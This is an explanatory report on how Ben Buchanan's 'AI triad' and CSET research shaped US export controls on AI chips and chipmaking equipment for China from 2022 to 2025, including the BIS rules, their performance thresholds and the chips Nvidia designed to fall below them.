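# The AI triad and US export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2025

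## Three inputs of AI and the case for controlling chip supply, 2019 to 2021

The AI triad describes machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from examples, as the product of three inputs: data, algorithms and computing power. Ben Buchanan, a cybersecurity scholar at Georgetown University, named it in August 2020. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to limit China's access to computing power through export controls, which are legal limits on what companies may sell abroad. The controls cover AI chips and the machines that make them.

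Much of the reasoning behind these controls appeared between December 2019 and January 2021 in papers from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown. Saif Khan wrote most of them. He and Ben Buchanan later took posts in the Biden administration and worked on the 2022 rule. In the interview *Ben Buchanan on AI*, Buchanan has since described the ideas he brought to the White House as hypotheses he believed were sound.

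### The triad

Buchanan (2020), in *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy*, summarised the triad in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." The data are examples, such as text or labelled photographs, and the algorithm is the procedure that finds patterns in them. Computing power, or compute, is the arithmetic the hardware performs. Engineers measure it in operations (FLOP) or in chips and the hours they run.

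AI developers need compute at two stages, training and inference. In training, the algorithm works through the data and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. In inference, the finished model processes new material, for instance to answer a question.

Buchanan was writing for national security officials, and the division is useful to them because different policies affect each input. Better algorithms come from talented people, so a government that wants them looks to visas and education. Data policy covers who may collect and use data. Compute comes from chips, which are physical goods that cross borders, so governments can influence it through trade policy and export controls.

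In a *Foreign Affairs* article published the same summer, Buchanan complained that policymakers focused almost entirely on data and algorithms, two areas where he thought China did well. He wrote that they treated compute as "a boring commodity", while he saw it as "a powerful point of leverage between nations".

Two results from the first half of 2020 gave good grounds for putting compute first. In January, researchers at OpenAI published what they called scaling laws, which showed that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as its developers add compute, data and model size. Ten times as much compute, used efficiently, cut their measure of error by about a tenth. In May, OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion adjustable numbers, which could attempt many tasks after seeing only a few examples. It differed from its predecessor, GPT-2, mainly in scale.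 If adding compute improves models this predictably, a country that runs short of it should fall behind. This inference assumes that both sides use similar algorithms, an assumption critics returned to in 2025.

### Which input can a government withhold?

Compute could be important to AI and still be impossible to control. Carrick Flynn, also at CSET, had examined this problem in February 2020, six months before Buchanan's paper. In 2018, Congress had told the Commerce Department to consider export controls on emerging technologies, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was considering AI among them. BIS controls exports mainly through licences, which companies must apply for before shipping a controlled item. *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn, 2020) reviewed the possible targets for controls and rejected most of them.

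Flynn began with general-purpose software, meaning libraries such as Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, which engineers use to build their own systems. He compared these libraries to a machinist's shop that can make any number of specialised tools. Their owners give them away, partly to gain free work from outside developers and partly to sell related products. A control would therefore restrict software that its owners want everyone to have. It would also make American laboratories less attractive to the foreign researchers they depend on.

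Untrained algorithms were no better a target, since researchers publish them openly and many are decades old. Flynn rejected controls on most datasets as well. He supported controls on narrow items, such as a trained surveillance system or data with a military use, but he thought existing rules on crime-control equipment and munitions already covered them.

On hardware, the remaining input, Flynn advised against broad controls on AI chips for the time being, because he expected China to respond by making its own. Controls on chipmaking equipment looked far more promising. By his figures, American firms held 47 percent of the world market, Japanese firms 30 percent and Dutch firms 17 percent. The most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips came from a single company, which made a few dozen a year at $116 million each and could not keep up with orders. Unlike software, which anyone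 can copy in seconds, a machine of that size and value would be hard to smuggle, and hard to copy without the decades of experience that went into it.

Flynn's tests measure how easily a government can withhold an input, while Buchanan addresses how much that input contributes to AI. The case for controls depends on both, and it would be weaker if the allied governments that host the equipment makers refused to take part or if better algorithms could make up for missing chips.

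Khan and his colleague Alexander Mann reasoned the same way in *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*, which CSET published in April 2020. In one sentence, they dismissed software, datasets and algorithms as poor targets for control and concluded that attention "naturally falls on the computer hardware". The rest of the paper explains why AI developers need the newest hardware.

### What older chips cost

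Chipmakers name each manufacturing generation, or node, in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer nodes. Each new node fits about twice as many transistors into the same area as the last. Transistors are the switches that perform calculations, and smaller ones run faster and use less energy. In 2020 the newest node was 5 nm.

AI chips gain a second advantage from their design. An ordinary processor does calculations largely in sequence, while an AI chip, such as a graphics processor (GPU), does many simple ones in parallel and at low numerical precision. *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan 2020) estimated the gain from newer manufacturing at a factor of at least 10 and from specialised design at 10 to 1,000. The two gains multiply, making a state-of-the-art AI chip 100 to 10,000 times as cost-effective as an old general-purpose chip. Training a leading system already cost millions of dollars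 on good hardware, and computation made up nearly 30 percent of OpenAI's costs in 2017.

But the larger figure overstates what controls on equipment could achieve. Chinese firms could already design advanced chips, and a firm cut off from new factories could still make a specialised AI chip at an older node, losing only the manufacturing gain.

*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) estimated that manufacturing penalty for four possible thresholds. It used a CSET model that was also used in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020). The model adds the cost of making a chip with a fixed number of transistors to the cost of running it for three years. Khan also estimated how much each threshold would cost equipment makers in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.

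| Nodes that the control would deny to Chinese factories | Cost of using the chips left to them, compared with 5 nm chips | Gross margin that equipment makers would lose over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | 25 times | $8.2 billion |
| 28 nm and below | 13 times | $6.3 billion |
| 16 nm and below | 5 times | $920 million |
| 5 nm and below | less than 2 times | minimal |

Khan called the 45 nm threshold the boldest option but thought that 28 or 16 nm would hold up better. China already had substantial capacity around 40 nm, while its 14 nm production was tiny. A 5 nm threshold would have blocked few sales, so it would have cost the suppliers almost nothing but also achieved little.

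These multiples are increases in cost, which a determined buyer can pay. A government that wants a single military system may accept a fivefold cost. The increase matters more to a company that trains one large model after another, because compute takes up so much of its budget.

### Lithography, the narrowest point

In his first paper on the subject, *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019), Khan identified lithography as the main chokepoint to control in the chip supply chain. A chokepoint is a necessary step that only a few firms or countries can perform. A lithography machine prints the outline of a chip's circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Light of a shorter wavelength can print finer lines.

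Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which manufacturers need to mass-produce 5 nm chips. For nodes between 45 and 7 nm, they can use an older type, the argon fluoride immersion scanner. ASML dominates that market too, with Japan's Nikon the only other supplier. Khan thought that without either kind of machine, Chinese factories would eventually fall back to 90 nm at best. Leading AI chips at the time needed 16 nm or smaller.

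He expected China to rely on foreign equipment for at least another decade. He thought the main obstacle was know-how that engineers acquire only by doing the work, more than money or blueprints. The forecast has held up reasonably well so far. The research group Epoch AI still counts ASML's EUV machines among the main chokepoints in the supply of AI chips.

Export controls at the time made little use of this leverage. Under American pressure, the Dutch government had declined in 2019 to renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China, but companies could still ship immersion scanners there. *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan, 2020) explains why. The rules covered machines with a "minimum resolvable feature" of 45 nm or less. Regulators calculated that figure as 0.35 times the wavelength of the light, divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of the lens's light-gathering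 angle. For the best immersion scanner, this gives 0.35 × 193 nm ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nm. The rules therefore did not cover it, although chipmakers could use it to produce 7 nm chips.

Even for controlled items, licences were seldom hard to get. Officials decided case by case, and in 2018 they approved all seven applications to send chipmaking equipment to China. Exporters did not need a licence to sell GPUs, the chips most used for training, to ordinary Chinese buyers.

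Khan wanted to replace case-by-case review of equipment sales to Chinese chip factories with a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to approve it. He set out three goals in a deliberate order:

1. Slow the building of advanced chip factories in China, by withholding lithography machines and, where possible, other tools, materials and software that the factories need.
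2. If that fails or proves politically impossible, slow the improvement of Chinese chip design, by withholding design software and intellectual property.
3. Once China depends on imported chips, deny them to dangerous users.

The second goal was a fallback because American design firms would lose sales and Chinese firms could pirate the software. The third goal depended on achieving one of the others, because a buyer who can make chips at home can ignore the seller's conditions.

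The United States makes neither EUV nor immersion scanners, so the plan depended on the Netherlands and Japan. If the Dutch refused, Khan suggested that Washington and Tokyo control other equipment in which their firms lead, such as advanced etching and inspection tools. He thought this was second-best because some of those tools work across many nodes and China was more likely to succeed in copying them. To win over reluctant partners, he proposed giving the affected companies public research money equal to their lost margins.

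The United States could also act alone through the foreign direct product rule, which lets it extend its controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. In 2020 it used a version of the rule to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips made abroad with American equipment. Khan acknowledged that this had worked but preferred controls that allies adopted together, because the rule imposes on friendly governments and is hard to enforce. He wanted to keep it for serious risks where cooperation had failed.

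### The warnings about controlling chips

Neither Flynn nor Khan recommended a broad ban on selling AI chips to China. Flynn was more explicit about the danger, arguing that if the United States restricted chip exports while China could still buy chipmaking equipment, China would invest heavily in its own chip industry and the United States would lose both sales and leverage.

Flynn's example was the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. In his account, export controls stopped Intel in 2016 from supplying Xeon processors for the machine. Its builders used a Chinese design, the SW26010, instead, and less than a year and a half later the TaihuLight was the world's fastest computer. He added that a Chinese factory may have made the chips with imported American equipment, though nobody had established which factory did. If so, the United States had blocked Intel's processors but allowed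 the export of equipment used to make their replacements.

Flynn gives the wrong year, and TaihuLight seems to be the wrong machine. Intel told The Register (2015) that the Commerce Department had informed it in August 2014 that it needed a licence for certain Chinese supercomputer projects, and had then rejected its application. On 18 February 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) added a military university and the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may receive American goods only under special licence requirements. BIS listed them because it believed that two other computers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, were used for nuclear weapons work. The blocked Xeons were meant for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, according to Fox Business' *The U.S. Government Crushes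 Intel Corporation's Chinese Supercomputer Chip Sales*. TaihuLight is in Wuxi, and BIS did not list the Wuxi centre until April 2021 (Federal Register, 2021).

Khan made the same link to TaihuLight in October 2020, and concluded that the ban had "backfired".

With the date corrected, Flynn's interval is right, since TaihuLight took first place in June 2016, sixteen months after the notice. But sixteen months is very little time to design a processor and build a record-breaking computer around it, so work on the Sunway chip was probably well under way before the ban. The episode shows that China could field a competitive processor of its own, but it is weak evidence that the ban caused China to do so. Tianhe-2 would have been a better example for Flynn, because its builders later replaced its Intel coprocessors with a Chinese design.

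Khan made a separate economic argument against a broad ban. Private buyers in China spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, Khan pointed out, while Chinese state subsidies to the domestic industry were about $15 billion a year. A general ban would push much of that private money towards Chinese chipmakers, helping them far more than the subsidies did. It could also do lasting damage to American chip firms. Khan therefore wanted exports "broadly permitted for peaceful, commercial uses" but refused to the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human-rights violators and firms that work with the military. Khan and Flynn had given the same advice a year earlier.

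Selling chips to some Chinese buyers and refusing others requires knowing who ends up with them, which Khan saw would be difficult. A barred organisation could set up a shell company and rent the same chips from an American cloud provider without importing anything. He proposed that sellers of leading AI chips report who buys them and how many, and that cloud companies check the identity of anyone who buys computing on a large scale.

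## The October 2022 rule

On 7 October 2022, BIS issued a rule restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips to every buyer in China, along with the equipment and services Chinese factories would need to make such chips. Several of the officials who worked on it had come to government from CSET.

### From CSET to the White House

In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a late 2025 ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan traced the rule to a small group that arrived at the White House in 2021 convinced that compute was central to AI. He named Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan, Teddy Collins and himself.

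Chhabra held the most senior post. He was a senior fellow at CSET from 2019 to 2021, according to P.D. Soros Fellowships' *About Tarun Chhabra*, and then joined the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign and defence policy staff, and became its senior director for technology and national security. He stayed in the White House until 2025 and led its policy on export controls, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. Khan joined the NSC from his CSET fellowship as a director for technology and national security. IFP's *Saif Khan* also lists a post as counselor to the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes BIS. Buchanan worked in the White House for all four Biden years, and Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan* lists his posts as NSC director for technology and national security and special advisor for AI.

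Collins, whose full first name is Tantum, was an assistant director at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he worked on AI and national security, according to GovAI's *Tantum Collins*. He had worked at the AI company DeepMind, and CSET's *Tantum Collins* lists him as a former CSET research fellow. Only McGuire seems to have had no CSET post. He had been director for research and analysis at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Chris McGuire* lists him as the NSC's deputy senior director from 2022 to 2024, a year later than Buchanan's account suggests. He also worked at the Office of Science and Technology Policy, possibly in 2021.

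The group needed more than a year to get its way. Buchanan recalled that the pandemic, Afghanistan and Ukraine took up most of senior officials' attention, and that few of them cared about AI. Jake Sullivan, the national security advisor, still heard the group out and gave it "a lot of rope". The scaling laws and GPT-3 had convinced Buchanan, but the controls also needed agreement between departments, a process he described as a slog. In one meeting, someone addressed him as "Professor Buchanan" and said that he had worked out the theory, but the people in the room were dealing with practice. Buchanan thought the theory had been the easy part, since he and others had published it in 2019 and 2020. He accepted that a decision to cut China off from an important technology, at the expense of a company as large as Nvidia, deserved some scrutiny.

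Buchanan wanted the most aggressive controls available. Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce who ran BIS, recalled in *Inside the Biden Administration’s Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* that the White House pushed to restrict more items, while the Commerce Department, which also has to promote economic growth, wanted a more tailored approach.

Sullivan made the change of policy public on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), he told a technology summit that staying a couple of generations ahead of competitors was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. Earlier in the speech he had credited advances in "computing hardware, algorithmic design, and large-scale datasets" with scientific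 discoveries and military modernisation. Those are the three inputs of the triad, though he did not use the term, and of the three he singled out hardware for the largest possible lead. He had also concluded from the controls that the United States and its allies placed on Russia that year that export controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time.

Before the October 2022 rule, BIS had written to Nvidia to restrict sales of its leading data-centre chips. In Brookings' *Global China* (2022), a public conversation held on 30 September, Chhabra said a public rule usually follows such letters. He explained that the restrictions were based on a combination of a chip's computing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. Two months before ChatGPT came out, he gave large language models and weapons development as reasons for concern.

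### The test for chips

The text that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) published created a new category of controlled goods, 3A090, for advanced chips. A chip falls into it only if it meets two conditions:

- Its processing speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, comes to 4,800 or more.
- It can exchange data with other chips at a total of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, not counting its traffic with ordinary memory.

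Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers a chip works with. A chip can usually do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying operations per second by bit length makes it possible to compare chips that use different bit lengths. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 4,800, the same as one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the rule uses the highest product. BIS excluded the faster speeds that manufacturers advertise for calculations that skip zeros.

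Nvidia's A100, a chip widely used to train AI models at the time, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 312 by the 16-bit length gives 4,992, which is 4 percent over the first threshold. The chip's interconnect runs at 600 GB/s, exactly the second threshold. The A100 therefore falls under 3A090, and any computer that contains it falls under a companion category.

The second threshold reflects how developers train large models. They divide the work among thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange partial results, so a fast chip with slow connections spends much of its time waiting. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* interprets the two thresholds as a simple equation in which performance depends on the quality of the chips and the number a developer can link together. But a chip had to meet both thresholds to fall in the category, so a manufacturer could take it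 out by slowing its interconnect without changing its processor, as Nvidia soon did.

BIS added a separate control on goods destined for supercomputers in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can reach 100 petaflops (100 quadrillion operations per second) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet. Exporters who know that a chip or computer will go into such a machine need a licence even if the chip falls below the 3A090 thresholds. The definition covers large AI clusters as well as machines for weapons research, because it does not depend on what the machine is for. By Nvidia's specifications, a little over 5,000 A100s in that space would meet it.

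### Goods made outside the United States

Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, so a control that covered only exports from the United States would have missed them. BIS therefore used the foreign direct product rule, which applies in two steps.

The first step concerns how a company made the product. A foreign product qualifies if it is the direct result of certain American technology or software. It also qualifies if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is itself the result of such technology. Advanced chip factories everywhere use American tools, so in practice nearly all advanced chips qualify. The second step concerns where the product is going or who is involved. BIS wrote two new versions of the rule and extended a third:

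| Version | Foreign-made goods it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced computing | Chips that meet both 3A090 thresholds, and computers containing them | The seller knows that they are going to China |
| Supercomputer | A wider range of chips and computers, including some below the thresholds | The seller knows that they will go into a supercomputer in China |
| Entity List | Almost any product that passes the first step | One of 28 named Chinese organisations is a party to the sale |

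Under the first version, a Taiwanese factory that makes A100s needs an American licence to ship them to Shanghai, even though the chips never pass through the United States. The rule also generally requires a Chinese company to get a licence before sending a foreign factory the production files for a 3A090-class chip of its own design.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already added the 28 organisations to the Entity List between 2015 and 2021. They include seven national supercomputing centres, chip designers such as Phytium, and AI companies such as SenseTime and Megvii. The older listings did little to restrict parts made abroad, and BIS officials noted that many supercomputer components based on American technology come from factories outside the United States.

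### Equipment, people and licences

For chipmaking, BIS added a category of controlled machines, 3B090, and a much broader control on Chinese factories that make any of these products:

- logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, or with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used at those nodes
- NAND memory, used for storage, with 128 layers or more
- DRAM, the working memory of computers, at 18 nm or less

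A supplier needs a licence for any item, even an ordinary spare part, that it knows will help such a factory develop or produce chips. If the supplier does not know what the factory makes, the requirement covers only specialised chipmaking goods. BIS also required licences for items that would help Chinese companies build their own chipmaking equipment. The logic threshold is close to the 16 nm option in Khan's 2021 estimates.

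The rule limited people more than goods, because "US persons", which include citizens, permanent residents and American companies, now needed a licence to ship, arrange or service even wholly foreign equipment for the advanced factories. Ambrose (2022) reports in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* that firms had to suspend some of their activities in China at once. Khan had identified a lack of know-how as the main obstacle to Chinese production, and this provision removed people who had it.

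BIS based the limits on a law against supporting weapons of mass destruction. That law had generally applied only to people who knew they were contributing to a weapons programme. BIS argued that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which joins civilian industry to the armed forces, made this hard to know. It therefore told Americans that work for any factory above the thresholds could contribute to weapons, whatever they knew about its customers.

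Most licence applications face a presumption of denial. The exception is for chipmaking items going to factories in China whose owners are based in the United States or an allied country. Officials judge those applications case by case, looking at the level of technology, the customers and the company's compliance plans. No such exception covers 3A090 chips, so an American company that wanted A100s for an office in Beijing would face the same presumption as a Chinese one. BIS expected about 1,700 additional applications a year, 1,600 of them from the controls on chips and computers.

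### How far the triad shaped the rule

The rule restricts only one of the triad's inputs, computing power. It covers software and technical knowledge for designing and making chips, but not AI models, their algorithms or their training data. BIS also exempted the new chip controls from its usual "deemed exports" rule, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. A Chinese engineer at an American chip company could therefore keep working. The exemption is consistent with CSET's view that America's lead in algorithms depends on foreign talent, although the chip companies would have wanted it anyway.

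The way BIS measured chips suggests that weapons simulation was not its main concern. The A100 crosses the 4,800 threshold on 16-bit arithmetic, which suits machine learning. Simulations of nuclear explosions usually need 64-bit arithmetic. By Nvidia's figures, the A100 performs at most 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second, and multiplying 19.5 by 64 gives a score of only 1,248. Officials concerned mainly with weapons simulation would probably have set a 64-bit threshold, as BIS did in its definition of a supercomputer.

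Buchanan's testimony supports this reading, but he was speaking three years later about a policy he is proud of. However, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* quotes the news site Semafor calling him "one of the key architects" of the chip restrictions.

The reasons BIS published are much broader than the triad. They begin with military modernisation and weapons of mass destruction, and include the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. BIS cites AI as a means to these ends, for example in faster military decisions, autonomous systems and radar jamming. It does not mention language models, which Chhabra had raised a week earlier. An agency has to justify its rules in terms of its legal powers, so the published reasons may not show which argument persuaded the White House, though Buchanan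 insists that those reasons were true.

He also said that the policy does not depend on assumptions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match people across most kinds of work. This counts against the idea that the administration acted mainly because it expected AGI, but not against the triad. The triad is only the claim that compute contributes to AI, and it was as useful to someone worried about better targeting software as to someone worried about AGI.

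Earlier export controls make it harder to attribute the October 2022 rule to the triad alone. BIS had been restricting Chinese supercomputing since 2015, five years before Buchanan's paper, and the first Trump administration added Huawei to the Entity List and applied the foreign direct product rule to it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), those actions mostly targeted particular companies, while the Biden administration relied more on controls that covered a technology and a whole country. China's policy of military-civil fusion gave officials a reason for that change independent of the triad.

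CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are about AI and only incidentally about semiconductors. The memory thresholds do not fit that argument well. NAND chips store files and do no arithmetic, so limiting the factories that make them looks more like an effort to hold back China's chip industry in general. Triad thinking probably had the most influence on the decision to control AI chips and on how BIS measured them. Its influence on the factory controls is harder to separate from older worries about China's industry and military.

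### Departures from the earlier advice

Khan and Flynn had wanted to deny chips only to dangerous users, such as the Chinese military, but the 2022 rule denied the best chips to everyone in China. In a January essay, the think tank CNAS (2023) wrote that the policy in effect erased the line between civilian and military uses of advanced chips and supercomputing. Chhabra stressed, however, that the restrictions applied only to the most advanced AI chips on the market, and Chinese companies could still buy slower ones.

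Khan had also wanted controls on equipment to come before controls on chips. BIS imposed both at once, before the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to restrict exports of their own machines. Chhabra had warned at Brookings that a control defeats its purpose if a foreign firm takes over the sales. Until the allies joined, American toolmakers risked losing sales to Dutch and Japanese competitors in this way.

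Estevez defended the timing later that month. JD Supra reported that BIS felt national security required the rule then, even though talks with allies, particularly the Netherlands, were still under way. NBR's *U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on the PRC* described Japan as having essentially complied initially, while the Dutch government said it would respond according to its own strategic interests. None of the allies liked the foreign direct product rule. The two large South Korean chipmakers received one-year exemptions. According to CSIS, the Dutch did not agree to restrict their more advanced immersion scanners until March 2023.

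Washington could have used the foreign direct product rule to block Dutch and Japanese machines from the start, which Buchanan called the more aggressive option. It negotiated instead, following Khan's advice to keep the rule in reserve while cooperation was still possible, though it imposed the rule on chips immediately. Buchanan said that, looking back, he would have liked to move faster on equipment.

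Because the ban covered all Chinese buyers, BIS did not have to tell harmless customers from dangerous ones, but it still had to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. The rule did not include Khan's proposals for reports on chip sales or identity checks by cloud companies. Buchanan said the best argument against the policy was that the government could not enforce it, though he never heard that argument at the time. He rejects it, but says he would have strengthened enforcement if he had had more freedom to act.

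## The revisions of 2023 and 2024

Nvidia kept selling AI chips to China after October 2022 by slowing their connections to other chips, which took them outside the rule. It sold the A800, a version of the A100, and the H800, a version of the newer and faster H100. According to the Congressional Research Service, both exchange data at 400 gigabytes per second (GB/s), well under the limit of 600. CSIS gives 300 GB/s for the H800, also under the limit.

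The A800 still scored 4,992 on the 2022 speed test, the same as the A100. Slower connections between chips lengthen training, but programmers can reduce the delay by sending less data or by sending it while the processors do other work. The Chinese company DeepSeek later used H800s for its language model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) recognized the problem within a year. In its October 2023 rule, it wrote that it had learned of other chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it had already restricted (BIS, 2023). The description fits the A800 and H800, and the rule extended the controls to both.

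### Speed and density

The 2023 rule dropped interconnect bandwidth as a test, so a fast chip now needs a licence however slowly it exchanges data with other chips. BIS kept its measure of speed, trillions of operations per second times bit length, and named it total processing performance (TPP). It also tightened the definition, because companies had complained that there were several ways to count operations. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the top category, 3A090.a. The A800's TPP alone puts it in this category.

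A manufacturer could also get around a limit on speed by selling smaller chips that each stay below it, and customers could buy more of them to make up the difference. BIS therefore added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's die, the piece of silicon that carries its circuits. Dividing a design into smaller chips lowers the TPP of each chip but leaves the performance density unchanged.

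The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. EvoKernel's *NVIDIA H200 SXM 141GB* lists a die of 814 mm² for the H200, a later chip with the same processor, which gives a density of 19.4. A chip one-eighth the size would have a TPP of about 1,980, far below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, high enough to put it in the top category. The density test starts only at a TPP of 1,600, so a chip one-tenth the size would fall below the threshold, but the customer would have to connect ten of them to replace one H100.

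BIS also created a lower category, 3A090.b. A data-centre chip belongs to a category if it meets the conditions in any one row of this table. The last column shows whether they are met by the H20, which Nvidia announced for the Chinese market a month after BIS released the rule.

| Category | TPP | Performance density | H20 (TPP 2,368, density 2.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any | TPP too low |
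| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | density too low |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | TPP too low |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | density too low |

Sales to China of data-centre chips in 3A090.a face a presumption of denial. Sellers can export chips in 3A090.b there under a licence exception if they notify BIS first, so that officials can assess the risk. BIS regarded these chips as weaker, but still capable of training large AI systems if the buyer had enough money. It exempted chips for gaming and other uses outside data centres if their TPP is below 4,800.

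The rule also covered more countries, 43 by CSIS's count. BIS had seen reports that Chinese firms were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. Exporters now needed a licence to sell to most countries that Washington associates with security risks, missile proliferation or an arms embargo. BIS would normally approve a sale unless it was to Macau or an embargoed country, or the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters there. This dealt with subsidiaries but did little about rented computing. BIS only asked for comments on that issue, including on the customer identity checks that Khan had proposed.

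### The H20

TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives the H20's speed as 296 trillion operations per second. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* specifies that this is for 8-bit numbers and that the chip manages 148 trillion operations on 16-bit ones. Both figures lead to the same TPP:

296 × 8 = 148 × 16 = 2,368

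The H20 has the same 814 mm² die as the H100, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. It falls just over 1 percent below the 2,400 threshold and about 9 percent below the 3.2 density threshold. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line". Because the chip is below both thresholds, Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence and without notifying BIS.

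The rule largely achieved its aim for training. Each H20 uses as much silicon as an H100 but can do only about 15 percent as much arithmetic, so a buyer would need nearly seven H20s to match one H100.

Inference depends more on memory. A language model writes its answer one word or piece of a word at a time, and for each piece the chip must read the model's weights. If the chip is serving only a few users, this reading takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 has 96 GB of memory and reads it at 4.0 terabytes per second, while the H100 has 80 GB and reads it at about 3.35. For a model that fills 70 GB, reading all the weights once takes about 17.5 milliseconds on the H20 and 21 on the H100. SemiAnalysis put the H20 more than 20 percent ahead of the H100 in language-model inference. The H100 regains its advantage when serving many users at once, because a chip can then use each weight it reads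 for all of them.

Neither TPP nor performance density measures memory, so the 2023 rule did not limit the H20's main strength. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, criticised Nvidia in December 2023 for designing chips around the limits. If a redesigned chip enabled China to do AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day". BIS did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025.

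### Older machines and a 7 nm phone chip

Controls on equipment also depend on choosing the right measure, in this case what a machine can print. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, trace the allied controls to an informal agreement in January 2023 between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Japan then restricted a broad range of chipmaking tools. The Dutch required licences for ASML's better immersion scanners, starting with a model called the NXT:2000i, but extended their controls to more scanners and to measurement tools only in September 2024. Chinese chipmakers used the delay to stock up.

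In September 2023, Huawei's new Mate 60 Pro phone turned out to contain a 7 nm processor. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made it, despite the 2022 rule's limits on Chinese factories. SMIC had no EUV machines, so it used immersion scanners and multi-patterning, in which the factory splits a dense pattern into several coarser ones and prints them one after another on the same layer. Every extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up with the last one, so costs rise and more chips fail. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made its own early 7 nm chips this way.

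CSIS treats the phone as the most dramatic sign that Washington had underestimated China's ability to get around technical thresholds. But the method was well known. Khan had pointed out in 2020 that immersion scanners could produce 7 nm chips, and SMIC was already selling some in 2022. SMIC had probably bought the scanners before the new controls began, so the phone is weak evidence that those controls were leaking and better evidence that they came too late to hold China at 16 nm.

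### The December 2024 rule

In December 2024, BIS added a control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip and feeds it data. CSIS attributes the control to a "memory wall", meaning that processors have become so fast that they often wait for data. The control bars sales to China of HBM2E (an improved second-generation version) and everything newer.

HBM is also a chokepoint. In 2023, South Korea's SK Hynix had 53 percent of the market, Samsung 38 percent and the American company Micron 9 percent. Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered HBM2E, and Huawei's leading AI processors relied on Samsung's version. The control therefore mainly affected Chinese chip designers, who needed to buy memory separately. It did not stop Nvidia from selling the H20, which came with its HBM already attached.

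The rest of the rule dealt mostly with equipment:

- BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools. Until then, a company could supply an advanced Chinese factory from a plant outside the United States, as long as no US person was involved. Now a single American chip could be enough to bring a foreign-made tool under the controls. BIS exempted tools shipped from Japan and the Netherlands, which had controls of their own.
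- It applied stricter terms to 16 organisations that it considered important to Huawei's chip supply, and added 140 to the Entity List, including factories and investment firms.
- It restricted tools that work across old and new nodes, and software that adapts older scanners for multi-patterning.

SMIC used a bridge with an automatic overhead track to carry wafers between an advanced factory and one for older chips. A supplier could therefore sell to the older factory and in effect equip both. In the new rule, BIS also told suppliers to treat such a physical connection as a warning sign.

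As of September 2025, BIS had not listed CXMT, the firm leading China's effort to make HBM, so CXMT could still buy American equipment. Whereas Nvidia had altered its chips, CXMT had reportedly just recalculated the features of its memory chips so that they fell on the permitted side of the 2022 threshold, according to the Congressional Research Service.

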